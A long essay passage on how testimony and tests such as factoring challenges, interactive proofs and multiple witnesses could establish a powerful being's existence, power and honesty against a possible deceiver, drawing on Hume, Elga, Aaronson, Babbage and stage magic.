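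Hume mentioned an Indian prince who had never seen ice and refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned justly, although his conclusion was wrong. Earman agrees that the prince was right to be suspicious, but thinks he should have stayed open to better evidence. The prince had presumably seen molten metal harden as it cooled, which gave him some reason to think that water might do the same.

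Earman finds that Hume's maxim, on its most reasonable reading, is little more than the truism that testimony makes a miracle credible only if it makes the miracle more likely than not. Whether any testimony can do so depends on the details. Religious enthusiasts may often be deceived about miracles, but people who didn't base their faith on miracles and were determined to keep false ones out of the record might be deceived much less often. Earman doesn't believe reports of alien abduction, however many people make them, because he thinks the stories come from television and other media. He says pieces of a flying saucer could change his mind.

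These criticisms show that the ceiling has to be estimated for each case and is not always low. They don't remove the ceiling, since Earman's own formulas contain it.

Evidence overcame well-founded doubt in the case of meteorites. When Laplace was young, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky as folklore. In 1803 a shower of stones fell near the French town of L'Aigle, and Jean-Baptiste Biot and other scientists studied the fragments. According to Jaynes, the evidence changed the minds of educated people, including Laplace. Villagers could easily have made up a story about falling stones, but scattering thousands of strange stones over the countryside would have been much harder.

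Jaynes had a similar experience with his own work. He and his student Larry Bretthorst developed a method for estimating the frequencies in signals such as those from nuclear magnetic resonance, which chemists use to study molecules. It was orders of magnitude more precise than the usual method. Jaynes thought people would have believed them at once if they had claimed an improvement of 50 per cent. But other scientists thought it more likely that the two men were charlatans than that any method could be so good.

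Jaynes and Bretthorst published many worked analyses and gave away their computer programs, so that doubters could try the method on any data they liked. Repeating the claim more forcefully would not have helped, because charlatans could do that too. A charlatan could also have prepared a few impressive examples, but he could hardly have written a program that worked on data he had never seen unless the method was sound. P(E | D) had therefore become very small, and scientists accepted the method even though it was as surprising as before.

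This test worked because the doubters chose the data and ran the programs themselves. If a deceiver controlled all their sensory input, the same test would hardly raise the limit on how confident they could reasonably be.

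## Can a very powerful being prove what it is?

The giant in Hanson's story declares only that it exists. A being that could fill the sky might also say that it has great power, that its power has no limit, and that it is honest and good. These four claims could be false for different reasons. An illness could make someone see a being that doesn't exist. A being with great power could pretend its power was unlimited, and a being with unlimited power could lie about being honest and good.

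### From a display to the power behind it

Suppose the giant seems to move the moon to the other side of the sky. If the moon really moved, something had the power to move it. If it didn't, something may have had the power to mislead everyone's eyes and telescopes. Either way, there is an agent far more powerful than any person. The main remaining possibility is that the witness is ill, drugged or dreaming.

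When the botanist Asa Gray asked Charles Darwin what would convince him that there was design in nature, Darwin replied that he would believe in design if he saw an angel and was "convinced from others seeing him that I was not mad". The biologist Jerry Coyne quotes the letter on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. Other witnesses make a private hallucination less likely, unless the observer is hallucinating them too. But an angel that everyone saw would show only that there are angels. To learn from it that someone had designed living things, Darwin would also have needed to know that the angel was well informed and honest.

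Unlimited power is harder to prove. A commenter on Coyne's *On P.Z. Myers on evidence for a god* (2010) pointed out that there can only be a finite number of miraculous recoveries, so a being wouldn't need infinite power to cause them. A single failure would disprove unlimited power, but proving it would mean testing every possible task. Another commenter replied that this is just the problem of induction, which affects all general claims. People reasonably believe that all copper conducts electricity, even though nobody has tested every piece.

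An example shows what is right in both comments. Suppose the witness is sure that the giant exists and divides her opinion about its power like this:

| The giant's power | Before it moves the moon | After it moves the moon |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak to move the moon | 90% | 0% |
| Limited, but enough to move the moon | 9% | 90% |
| Unlimited | 1% | 10% |

This assumes that a giant with unlimited power and one with limited but sufficient power are equally likely to move the moon. Unlimited power is now ten times more probable than before, because moving the moon rules out the weaker giants. But the odds of unlimited power against limited but sufficient power are still 1 to 9. Greater feats would rule out more of the limited giants, so a long series of them could make unlimited power probable without ever proving it.

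A being can prove its power through greater feats only if those feats require greater power. A being that controls the witness's brain doesn't need more power to make her see a galaxy change shape than to make her see a teacup do so. It may need less for the galaxy, because she can pick up the teacup and examine it, and Dennett thought this kind of exploration made a hallucination hard to produce.

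### Could anything convince an atheist?

In October 2010 the biologist P. Z. Myers wrote that no evidence could ever persuade him that there is a god. Coyne, also an atheist, disagreed, and in *Can there be evidence for God?* (2010) he described a deliberately silly test case. A robed being who calls himself Jesus descends with angels onto Myers's campus, in front of sceptical witnesses and cameras. He turns Myers's arms into tentacles and back, then heals a group of amputees at the Mayo Clinic. Coyne thought it would then be more reasonable to accept a god than to insist it was a trick, as long as people were ready to change their minds if they later discovered that it was.

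Myers replied with eight reasons why nothing would persuade him. He argued, among other things, that believers keep changing what "god" means, so there is no definite claim to test, and that a 900-foot Jesus wouldn't match what any religion describes. Coyne answered with a definition, "A non-material being who is omnipotent, omniscient, and good", and saw no reason why such a being should resemble the one in any scripture.

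Myers also pointed out that scientists can't explain everything about embryos or stars, and that their ignorance isn't evidence for a god. He said that if he saw a Madonna in a field, he would first suspect brain damage. Coyne replied that independent records could rule out faulty perception, and that a "legion of magicians" could help rule out fraud.

Coyne's reply works well for showing that a being exists and has great power. Regrown limbs would still be there a week later, and surgeons who had never met could examine them separately. But his definition of a god also includes unlimited power, unlimited knowledge and goodness, and healed amputees are weak evidence for those. The same problem affects another of his examples, a rigorous experiment in which sick people recover if others pray for them to God and Jesus, but not if they pray to Allah or Vishnu. A being that wanted people to become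 Christians could produce that result whether or not Christianity was true.

The writer Greta Christina, whom Coyne quotes in *Greta Christina on The Controversy* (2010), would accept some evidence for a god but wants more than a few miracles. She thinks a religion would also have to explain why the miracles were happening now, when physical causes had always explained the world best before. In terms of Bayes' rule, she is asking how probable the miracles would be if the god were real. A god who has never visibly intervened seems unlikely to start now, and an alien who had only just arrived would explain the timing better.

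The science writer Michael Shermer thinks an alien is the most that anyone could discover. In *Shermer's Last Law* (2002) he proposed that "any sufficiently advanced extraterrestrial intelligence is indistinguishable from God", adapting Arthur C. Clarke's remark about technology and magic. He defended this against Coyne in *God, ET, and the Supernatural* (2012), arguing that technology develops much faster than species evolve, so any aliens people met would probably be hundreds of thousands or millions of years ahead of them. People couldn't tell whether such a being had absolute power or only vastly more than humans do. Coyne accepts that aliens might turn out to be responsible, which is one reason he would believe only provisionally.

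But if no observation could distinguish God from an alien, none could favour the alien either, so someone who already thought God more likely should continue to think so. Shermer also argues that the being should be called an alien because anything science can detect is part of nature, so any god that scientists discovered would be a natural being. This settles what to call the being, but not whether its power has limits.

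### Is unlimited power the simpler explanation?

In *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe*, the philosopher Richard Swinburne (2010) says he thinks that when explanations fit the evidence equally well, the simpler one is more likely to be true. Suppose someone finds three pages of a connected argument in similar handwriting. Three philosophers might each have written the whole argument and lost all but one page, but it is much more likely that one philosopher wrote all three pages. Likewise, physicists say that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, although a power of 2.00000000001 would fit their measurements too.

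By this standard, Swinburne argues that a person with no limits is simpler than one with some particular large amount of power, because "unlimited" is a familiar idea and a specific limit is an arbitrary number. Internet Infidels' *Revisiting Infinity* quotes him as saying that a finite limit "cries out for an explanation".

Swinburne also argues that a perfectly free and omnipotent being would be good. He holds that anyone who believes an action is good has some desire to do it, and that people choose badly only because they also have non-rational desires. A being without non-rational desires is "perfectly free" in his sense. If it is also omnipotent, it must know what it can do, and he thinks this requires it to know all moral truths. It will therefore do the best action whenever there is one. Omnipotence alone wouldn't guarantee this, because an omnipotent being could be spiteful. Swinburne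 replies that a being without spite is simpler.

*Is theism a simple hypothesis?* (Miller, 2015) reviews several objections. Jeremy Gwiazda and Herman Philipse point out that people can understand a googolplex without understanding infinity, so infinity isn't obviously the simpler idea. M. C. Bradley notes that unlimited power also raises the question of why it isn't limited.

Mark Wynn argues that there is only one way to have unlimited power but countless ways to have limited power. Suppose unlimited power is 1,000 times as probable as any particular limited amount, but there are a million limited amounts to consider. Then the being's power is still 1,000 times as likely to be limited as unlimited.

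Miller replies with an analogy from physics. The existing evidence fits the law that all protons have the same charge and the claim that all except one do almost equally well. The second claim could also be true in vastly more ways, because any proton could be the exception. Yet physicists believe the law, so they must treat its lack of exceptions as a strong reason to believe it. Miller thinks that, for the same reason, a being who can do everything is more probable than one who can do everything except scratch his left ear.

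This is a good answer to Wynn if the rival is a god with an arbitrary gap in his powers. It works less well against Shermer's alien, whose limits would come from its energy supply, its technology and the laws of physics. Miller himself says that a restriction makes a hypothesis much less simple only if the restriction needs explaining and all the available explanations are contrived.

Swinburne is also trying to answer a different question, why there is a universe. Someone convinced by his argument would still have to ask whether a figure she saw in the sky was God or something else.

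### The same display from an honest being and a liar

William Shatner wanted the crew in the *Star Trek* film he directed to search for God. According to Scientific American, the studio feared this would offend some believers and insisted that the deity be a malicious alien impersonating God for its own gain. The crew therefore had to find out whether the being was lying as well as how powerful it was.

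Suppose the witness thinks a being this powerful is three times as likely to be a liar as to be honest. In 400 imaginary cases, 100 of the beings are honest and 300 are liars. If half of each kind would tear the sky open, she would see a torn sky in 50 cases with an honest being and 150 with a liar. The odds that the being is honest were 1 to 3 before the display and are 1 to 3 afterwards:

1/3 × (0.5 / 0.5) = 1/3

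The odds do change if one kind is more likely to produce the display. If 90 per cent of liars would tear the sky open to impress people but only 30 per cent of honest beings would, she would see the torn sky in 270 cases with a liar and 30 with an honest being. The odds of honesty would then fall to 1 to 9.

What a powerful being says may reveal more about what it is than its power does. In the Bible, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. *What Did Abraham Actually Know?* (Bernard, 2015) recounts that Immanuel Kant doubted anyone could be certain enough that such a command came from God to kill because of it. Abraham had to weigh his confidence that the voice was God's against his confidence that killing his son was wrong, and Kant thought he should have trusted his moral judgment over the voice.

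A witness can more easily discover that a being is bad than that it is good. A terrible command is strong evidence that a being isn't good, because a good being would rarely give one. A kind message is much weaker evidence that it is good, because a liar trying to win someone's trust would also send one.

Goodness doesn't guarantee honesty either. In the film *Life Is Beautiful*, a father in a concentration camp lies to his small son out of love, telling him that they are playing a game. If Swinburne's God always does what is best, people can rely on his word only if lying is never best.

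### Reasons for lying that nobody can see

Some theists have particular difficulty ruling this out. In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and dies slowly with nobody there to see it. He could think of no good that would justify a perfectly good God in allowing this. He concluded that there probably is no such good, and therefore that a perfectly good God probably doesn't exist.

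Sceptical theists reply that God might have reasons for allowing evil that humans can't see, so our failure to find one is poor evidence that none exists. The philosopher Stephen Law explains in *Erik Wielenberg's argument re sceptical theism defended and developed* (Secular Frontier, 2014) that, on this view, people can't reasonably assign any probability to the claim that an evil has no justification.

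Wielenberg (2010), in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, applies the same reasoning to God's statements:

1. People can't think of a good reason for God to lie to them about, say, life after death.
2. According to sceptical theists, failing to think of a reason that would justify God doesn't show that there is none.
3. So, for all people know, God has a good reason to lie to them about life after death.
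4. So they can't know that there is life after death solely because God has said so.

Wielenberg argues that sceptical theists must either accept this conclusion or give up their reply to Rowe. He doesn't argue that God lies. Accepting the conclusion would be a serious problem for any religion that relies on revelation. He also cites biblical passages that might describe divine deception, including the command to Abraham, which God withdrew at the last moment, but he notes that scholars disagree about how to read them.

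Aaron Segal argues in *Sceptical theism and divine truths* (2011) that Wielenberg's argument is less plausible than the sceptical theists' argument about evil, so sceptical theists can accept their own argument and reject his. Justin McBrayer and Philip Swenson instead argue that God would tell the truth "other things being equal". They say sceptical theism rules out only judgements about what God would do once every reason is taken into account. In *Wielenberg's Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson's response* (2013), Law objects to their reply.

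McBrayer and Swenson's reply raises a problem, because other things being equal, God would also save the fawn. If that presumption is too weak to support Rowe's conclusion, it is hard to see why the presumption of honesty is strong enough to support trust in revelation. They would need to show that God is less likely to have hidden reasons for lying than for allowing suffering. Theists who think they can see why God allows evil avoid this problem, because they don't need the sceptical reply to Rowe.

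Even without settling this dispute, the witness under the sky can learn from it that the more a being's knowledge exceeds hers, the less she can tell about its motives by asking what she would do in its place.

### Neo and the red pill

A powerful being can also mislead someone by revealing a real deception and then lying about the reality behind it. In the film *The Matrix* (1999), the rebel leader Morpheus offers a computer programmer, Neo, a red pill. Neo swallows it and wakes in a pod. Morpheus's crew take him aboard their hovercraft and tell him that machines have kept humanity in a simulation, where he has spent his whole life, and he believes them.

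The philosopher Adam Elga (2003), in *Why Neo was too confident that he had escaped the Matrix*, a one-page handout, agrees that something very strange has happened to Neo. But he lists four kinds of explanation:

1. **Escape.** Neo's life as a programmer was a simulation, and he has left it to live as a rebel.
2. **Entry.** Neo's life as a programmer was real, and the pill put him into a simulation of being a rebel.
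3. **Transport.** Neo's life as a programmer was real, and the pill took him to a different place, where rebels wrongly believe that they have escaped from a simulation.
4. **No exit.** Neo is in a simulation throughout. He may have left a smaller simulation inside a larger one, or a single simulation may give him both lives.

Neo is sure that he has escaped the Matrix. Elga argues that two other possibilities explain what Neo has seen and heard just as well, namely that he entered a simulation or that he never left one. Perhaps the possibility that he was transported does too. If he had entered a simulation, it could show him a pod, a hovercraft and a crew who told him he had escaped. The crew can't help him tell which possibility is true, because they would say the same thing in each case.

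Elga thinks Neo's special role counts against the rebels' story that he has escaped, even though it seems to confirm it. The rebels come to believe that Neo is "The One", who will defeat the machines, and he develops extraordinary powers. If he had simply escaped, it would have been very unlikely beforehand that he, of all people, would turn out to be The One. Finding himself the hero would be much less surprising if someone had built a simulation for him.

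Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose Neo initially thinks escape is 1,000 times as likely as a simulation built for him. Suppose also that he would have one chance in a million of being The One if he had escaped, and one chance in two in the simulation. Learning that he is The One changes the odds of escape to:

1,000 × (1/1,000,000) / (1/2) = 1/500

He should now think the simulation 500 times as likely as escape.

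Neo might object that the rebels freed him because Morpheus already thought he was The One, so his role is no coincidence. But he would still have to explain the earlier coincidence that they came looking for him, out of everyone in the simulation. A better objection is that nobody knows how often people in simulations are heroes. If most simulations gave people dull lives, the evidence would be much weaker.

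Elga leaves readers to consider whether the usual reasons for rejecting sceptical hypotheses would help Neo. One reason is that massive deception is inherently less plausible than senses that basically work. But if anything, this favours entry over escape, because escape means that Neo was deceived for his whole life, while entry means that the deception began when he took the pill.

A being that appeared to the witness and told her she was the most important person in the world would give her a similar reason for doubt. Hanson's giant doesn't raise this problem because it speaks to everybody.

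### Acts and records that a liar would avoid

The witness will have more reason to think the being is honest if it does something that honest beings do more often than liars. A good candidate is an act by which a liar would lose more than an honest being. For instance, the being could teach people how to block its powers. If it wishes them well, it may lose little by this, but if it plans to exploit them, it gives up its means of doing so. Suppose 60 per cent of honest beings would do this and 10 per cent of liars would. If the witness started with odds of 1 to 3 that the being is honest, seeing it do this would raise them to 2 to 1.

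Generosity alone is less useful as evidence. A very powerful being might give up almost nothing by curing cancer, so a liar could do it to win people's trust. To judge how much a being sacrifices, the witness has to know something about what it wants, just as the juror needed to know what the barrister wanted. She also has to know that the sacrifice is real, since a being could teach people a method for blocking its powers and then pretend that the method worked.

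She could also keep a long record of what the being says and check it. If she has a one in two chance of catching a careless liar in a falsehood each time he makes a statement, his chance of getting through 20 statements uncaught is about one in a million. But checking the record wouldn't expose a patient liar, who tells the truth until he needs her to believe a lie that matters.

Suppose that, of the 300 liars in the earlier example, 270 are careless and 30 are patient. This is how many of each kind would have a perfect record:

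| | Honest | Careless liars | Patient liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 270 | 30 |
| After 20 statements | 100 | About 0.0003 | 30 |
| After 1,000 statements | 100 | Practically 0 | 30 |

After 20 statements, the probability that the being is honest has risen from 25 per cent to about 77 per cent. Another 980 statements hardly change it, because the only liars left are the patient ones. Here again, the possibility of deception limits how strong the evidence can be, and the limit depends on the number of patient liars.

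Human fraudsters can be patient too. For many years, Bernard Madoff paid investors who asked for their money back, which helped persuade others to trust him with theirs. In 2008, more investors asked at once than he could pay.

Some true statements are also better evidence of honesty than others. If a being correctly predicts an earthquake, it may have caused the earthquake itself. A correct solution to a hard mathematical problem shows ability, but not honesty. A true statement is stronger evidence if, like the barrister's admission, it harms the being's interests, or if the being could have gained a great deal by lying with little risk of discovery. But people can seldom check the statements that are safest to lie about.

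A deceiver who wants something soon may decide that a lie isn't worth it if he has to be truthful and helpful for a century first, and people will have benefited in the meantime. So a long record of truth and help rules out deceivers who are in a hurry or who might lose their power before they could use it. It does much less to rule out a being that expects to live for millions of years, for whom a century would be a short wait.

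## Which tests work against a deceiver, and what do they take for granted?

People can check some claims without trusting whoever makes them. If a stranger says that 31 divides 23,467, his honesty doesn't matter, because anyone can do the division. A witness who can't tell whether a being is honest or a patient liar might therefore learn more by giving it a task whose answer the witness can check than by studying its record.

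No test works against every deceiver. Each one rules out certain kinds of deception but relies on something the deceiver must not control, so it fails once he has enough access.

### Asking for the factors of a large number

Rodriguez (2006), in *A Methodology for Studying Various Interpretations of the N,N-dimethyltryptamine-Induced Alternate Reality*, proposed a way to find out whether the beings that people meet after taking DMT exist outside the user's mind. It relies on prime numbers, which nothing divides except 1 and the number itself. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but working out which primes someone multiplied is very hard. The test has four steps:

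1. Before taking the drug, a volunteer memorises a number that is the product of two primes.
2. During the five minutes or so in which people usually meet the beings, she asks them to factor it.
3. She comes back with one of the primes.
4. Someone divides the original number by it, which gives the other prime.

In another version, one volunteer gives the beings a number that only he knows, and a second volunteer collects the answer from them. Rodriguez preferred factoring to having the beings pass on a message, because the volunteers might share a message by reading each other's minds.

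Rodriguez suggested numbers that a drugged person could remember, such as 23,467, which is 31 × 757. These are far too small. Someone who tried the primes in order would find 31 on the eleventh division. Even a random guess would be right one time in 36, because the smaller factor must be one of the 36 primes below 154. Rodriguez also pointed out that a correct answer might mean only that the drug had improved the volunteer's arithmetic.

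*DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, recommends factoring a number of at least 800 digits. Memory experts can memorize a number that long in an hour, but bringing back a factor with hundreds of digits would be harder. In 2015 the record for remembering digits read aloud at one per second was 456. As a compromise, Gwern suggests a 400-digit number with a 200-digit factor.

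The test also requires a number whose factors haven't been published. Scott Alexander's short story *Universal Love, Said The Cactus Person* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) is based on Rodriguez's idea. The narrator takes DMT and begs a cactus person and a big green bat to factor a 100-digit number, so that people will take their message seriously, but they don't give him the factors. The number is RSA-100, from a well-known set of factoring challenges, and its factors have been public since 1991. Even if the narrator had come back with the right answer, a sceptic could have said that he had looked it up.

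After the narrator wakes up, the two beings compare their answers and find that they agree. They could have passed the test all along but didn't care to. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that the beings aren't real. Gwern calculates that ten unanswered requests would still be compatible with beings that answer more than a quarter of the time.

Success in factoring the number would be much stronger evidence, as long as the deceiver didn't choose the number. Otherwise he could multiply two huge primes and arrange for the witness to receive the product. She could prevent this by announcing in advance a rule for generating the number, such as a way to turn next week's lottery results into a long number. A number chosen this way may have small factors that anybody could find, so to pass, the being would have to supply the large ones.

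A correct answer would then rule out illness, dreaming and most human hoaxers. The number must be too large for people to factor with current methods. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that a researcher at Anthropic factored a 270-digit number in September 2026 with the help of the company's AI model, Claude. Ivezic considered RSA-2048, which has 617 digits, still out of reach of ordinary computers.

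People may also be able to do more than they have made public. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes rumours in late November 2026 that an AI company had found a much faster way to factor. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejected the rumours of a practical method but thought AI companies might have other unpublished results about codes. A witness who asked the giant in the sky for factors would therefore have to consider that a human crew might have a secret method.

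The test's great advantage is that the answer can be checked again later. If the witness forgets how she checked it, she can multiply the factors again, or a stranger can do so ten years later. But a deceiver with access to her memory could still make her misremember where the number came from.

If a deceiver controls all of a person's sensory input, she can't use a calculator to check the factors he gives her for a large number, because he can make it show any product he likes. She would have to multiply them in her head, and long multiplication of two 200-digit numbers takes 40,000 single-digit multiplications. An ordinary computer could easily factor any number small enough for her to check mentally, so she would learn little from a correct answer about who was deceiving her.

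### Questioning a wizard

Factoring makes a good test because the answer is short and easy to check. For many other questions, nobody knows of a short answer that would settle them. Computer scientists have found that even then, a weak checker can sometimes establish the truth by questioning a far more powerful agent he doesn't trust.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains this with an all-powerful wizard, Merlin, and a sceptical king, Arthur. They have two graphs, G and H, each made up of about 10,000 dots with lines joining some of them. The graphs count as the same if relabelling the dots of one would turn it into the other. Merlin says that they are different. He can't prove this by going through every possible relabelling, since the list would not fit in the observable universe. But Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson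 found a test that Arthur can use:

1. Arthur tosses a coin where Merlin can't see it, and picks G or H accordingly.
2. He shuffles the labels on the graph he picked and sends Merlin the result.
3. Merlin has to say whether it came from G or H.
4. They repeat this as often as Arthur likes.

If the graphs are different, Merlin can always work out which one Arthur started with. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of G looks exactly like a shuffled copy of H, and Merlin can only guess. His chance of guessing right is one in two for a single round, one in 2<sup>20</sup> (about one in a million) for 20 rounds in a row, and about one in 10<sup>30</sup> for 100.

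Merlin's motives and power make no difference to this calculation, because he can't work out how the coin landed from a graph that would look the same either way. Arthur can therefore learn the truth about the graphs even if Merlin lies whenever he can get away with it.

Arthur probably didn't need Merlin here, because computers can usually compare two graphs quickly in practice. The method matters more for harder questions. IP, short for "interactive proof", is the set of questions that a prover can settle through such a conversation with a checker who has a reasonable amount of time. PSPACE is the set of questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. "Reasonable" here means the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that the two sets are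 the same (IP = PSPACE).

For example, working out who can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex might take longer than the age of the universe if the board is huge. According to Shamir's theorem, a being that knew the answer could convince an ordinary person who has an ordinary computer in a manageable time.

In this method, the prover and the checker turn the question into a claim about the total of an enormous sum. The prover states the total and gives a formula for how it breaks down into parts. The checker confirms that the formula fits the total, then picks a number at random and asks the prover to justify the formula's value at that number. If the total is false, a formula that fits it must also be false, and a false formula of this kind agrees with the true one at only a few numbers. If they agree at ten numbers and the checker picks from a billion, the prover has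 one chance in 100 million of escaping detection at that step. Otherwise, the prover has to defend another false value, now for a shorter sum, and the process repeats until the checker can work out the sum alone.

The theorem also implies that one prover can't settle any question outside PSPACE in this way, and the questions it can settle are all mathematical. The giant could use this method to prove that it knows who wins at Hex, but not that it made the universe or that it means well.

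The test with the graphs also relies on a non-mathematical assumption, that Merlin can't see into Arthur's study. If he could, he would know how the coin had landed and could answer every question correctly even if the graphs were the same. Aaronson concludes that Merlin's proof can convince Arthur only to the extent that Arthur believes Merlin lacks such powers. In some other interactive proofs, including Shamir's, the prover may see each random choice after the checker makes it, but must not be able to predict or control it. Anyone who thinks the prover might know the future can't rely on these tests.

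Arthur also needs a reliable memory. If Merlin can change what Arthur remembers about the coin, he can make every wrong answer seem right. In 20 rounds, Merlin would need to do this only about ten times, since half his guesses would be right by chance.

Unlike a list of factors, the result can't be checked again later. When they finish, Arthur has a record of 20 coin tosses and 20 matching answers, which he could have made up, so he can't use it to convince anyone else. If he comes to doubt his memory of the test, he will have to repeat it.

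A deceiver who controls only the witness's surroundings can't cheat if she tosses the coin where he can't see it. One who controls all her sensory input produces the sight of the coin himself, so he always knows how it landed. She would have to make the random choice and shuffle the graph in her head, which she could do only with very small graphs. Even that would fail against a deceiver who could read her thoughts.

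### How many witnesses?

Arthur could also question two wizards separately, like a detective who puts suspects in different cells so they can't agree on a story. Aaronson explains that this kind of proof works only if the wizards can't communicate during the questioning. The same condition applies to ordinary witnesses.

Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, thought that enough witnesses could establish even a miracle. In *Chapter X. On Hume's Argument against Miracles*, from a book of the 1830s, he imagines witnesses who are each wrong one time in a hundred. If their errors are independent, two witnesses will both be wrong about one time in 10,000, and six will all be wrong one time in a trillion (10<sup>12</sup>). Babbage put the odds against a dead man's return to life at 200 billion to one, so six witnesses agreeing in a falsehood would be five times as improbable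 as the miracle.

Babbage, in *Appendix Note E, On Hume's Argument against Miracles*, works through a harder case. The miracle now has a probability of about one in a trillion, and each witness states one falsehood for every ten truths. He calculates that 25 witnesses are enough. This is a demanding standard, because it requires their testimony to be less likely to be false than the miracle was to happen in the first place. Thirteen witnesses would already make the miracle about ten times as likely as not:

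10<sup>−12</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 10

Babbage's mathematics is right, but he assumes that the witnesses are independent and rules out collusion from the start. A deceiver can make them all wrong at once without any collusion. Suppose the odds are a million to one in favour of deception over a real marvel. The witness then consults six channels, meaning separate sources of information such as a friend abroad, a camera and an observatory. All six would report a real marvel, and a deceiver has one chance in ten of fooling each. If he has to fool them separately, six matching reports bring the odds to even:

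1,000,000 × (1/10)<sup>6</sup> = 1

But if he controls all six together, he needs to succeed only once. The odds are then still 100,000 to one in favour of deception:

1,000,000 × 1/10 = 100,000

The witness probably won't know which kind of deceiver she faces. Even a small chance of common control makes a large difference:

| Chance that one deceiver controls every channel | Odds of deception after six matching reports | Lowest possible odds, however many channels report |
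|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | No limit |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 101 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Certain | 100,000 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 |

If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that one deceiver controls every channel, six channels provide nearly as much evidence as 6,000 would. An observer would do better to look for a channel that the deceiver is unlikely to control than to add more channels.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed criticised Babbage's argument in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015). Philosophical Disquisitions' *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018) describes his main example, in which hundreds of honest and sensible people who have never met and can't communicate sit in sealed cells around a stage. Each writes down what happens, and all report that a man walked across a tank of water.

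The witnesses haven't influenced one another, but their reports still aren't independent in the way Babbage needs. To multiply the probabilities, he has to assume that if no miracle happened, one person's false report doesn't make the next person's more likely. But a false report from the first cell suggests that the man has a good trick, which will probably fool the person in the next cell too. The first few reports still help because they rule out clumsy tricks, but after that, another hundred people looking at the same stage will add very little.

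Real cases are usually worse than this. St Paul wrote that 500 people had seen the risen Jesus, but Philosophical Disquisitions points out that this is one report about 500 witnesses, not 500 reports.

Complete agreement can even be a bad sign. *Too good to be true* (2016) examines identity parades, where witnesses try to pick a criminal out of a group. In the case it describes, if there is a 1 per cent chance that the parade is strongly biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can make his guilt 95 per cent certain. To illustrate this with invented figures, suppose guilt and innocence start out equally likely. Witnesses at a fair parade pick a guilty suspect half the time and an innocent one 10 per cent of the time, but at a biased parade they pick him 90 per cent of the time either way. If three out of three witnesses identify him, he is about 94 per cent likely to be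 guilty. If ten out of ten do, that falls to about 56 per cent, because ten witnesses at a fair parade would hardly ever all agree.

Different channels of evidence help more than many similar ones. In Ahmed's example, someone could stand under the tank and look for a hidden platform. The witness who saw the giant could ask whether gravity meters had registered anything. A giant made of ordinary matter would have pulled on them, but a picture projected onto the clouds would not. A deceiver could also tamper with the meters, but that would be a different task from projecting a picture.

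Consulting many channels rules out faults in a single observer and deceivers who can reach only some of the channels. It does nothing against a deceiver who controls all the witness's sensory input, because he also controls the reports she reads.

### Five hundred cockroaches and a borrowed phone

All these tests assume that the witness knows how someone might cheat. Gwern's *Hacking Smartphone ESP Apps* shows how hard that is, using a test that seems almost impossible to rig. A man who says he is psychic borrows someone's phone. An app on the phone shows a grid of blank squares, and he guesses which one the app has chosen. The owner installed the app before she had heard of him. She watches the screen as he taps, and he does far better than chance.

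Gwern lists dozens of ways the man might have done it. The app may choose its squares in a predictable way, or the man may have written it years ago and put it on sale with a hidden way to cheat. Publishing such a simple app might cost a few thousand dollars, which is less than many stage tricks cost. A friend across the room could work out the answer and signal it with a cough. The man could swap the phone for an identical one, or play a video of a successful session and pretend to tap along.

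A small fault in the app would be enough. On a grid of 16 squares, a guess should be right 6.25 per cent of the time. If the app counts a tap on a corner as a tap on all four squares that meet there, the rate rises to 25 per cent. In 40 taps he would then expect ten hits instead of two or three. Someone guessing honestly would get ten or more in about one in 7,400 runs of 40 taps, so the owner could safely rule out luck but, as with Mrs Stewart's card guessing, not cheating.

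Other methods distort the owner's memory without any access to her brain. The man can talk quickly so that she loses count, or dismiss his early misses as a warm-up. If she isn't sure whether he got 13 or 14 right, she may accept 14 because a stranger says it. The number may have grown to 20 by the time she tells her friends.

People overlook such methods partly because they seem like too much effort, but almost nothing would be too much effort for an agent with vast power. Gwern quotes the magician Teller's advice: "Make the secret a lot more trouble than the trick seems worth." Teller and his partner, Penn Jillette, once spent weeks preparing to produce 500 live cockroaches from a top hat on a television presenter's desk. They hired an insect expert and built a secret compartment out of one of the few materials that cockroaches can't cling to.

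The best way to guard a test against deception is to ask skilled deceivers to attack it before anyone relies on it. They try to get the same result by trickery, the researchers block each method that works, and the deceivers try again. This gives some idea of how often a cheat could produce the observation, and that frequency limits how strongly the observation can support an extraordinary claim.

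Researchers who don't guard against deception can be badly misled. In 1979 the magician James Randi arranged for two young conjurors to volunteer as psychics at a parapsychology laboratory in St Louis. He also sent the laboratory advice on how to prevent trickery. The conjurors bent spoons and blew fuses by simple sleight of hand, and Randi revealed the hoax in 1983.

But a test that rules out every known trick may still miss an unknown one. A performer may also combine several methods, and Gwern notes that one who proves he isn't using a particular method may have switched to another. Testing by magicians therefore assumes that the deceiver isn't much more inventive than the magicians. That assumption is reasonable for a man with a borrowed phone, but much less so for a being that can fill the sky, even if it controls only the witness's surroundings.

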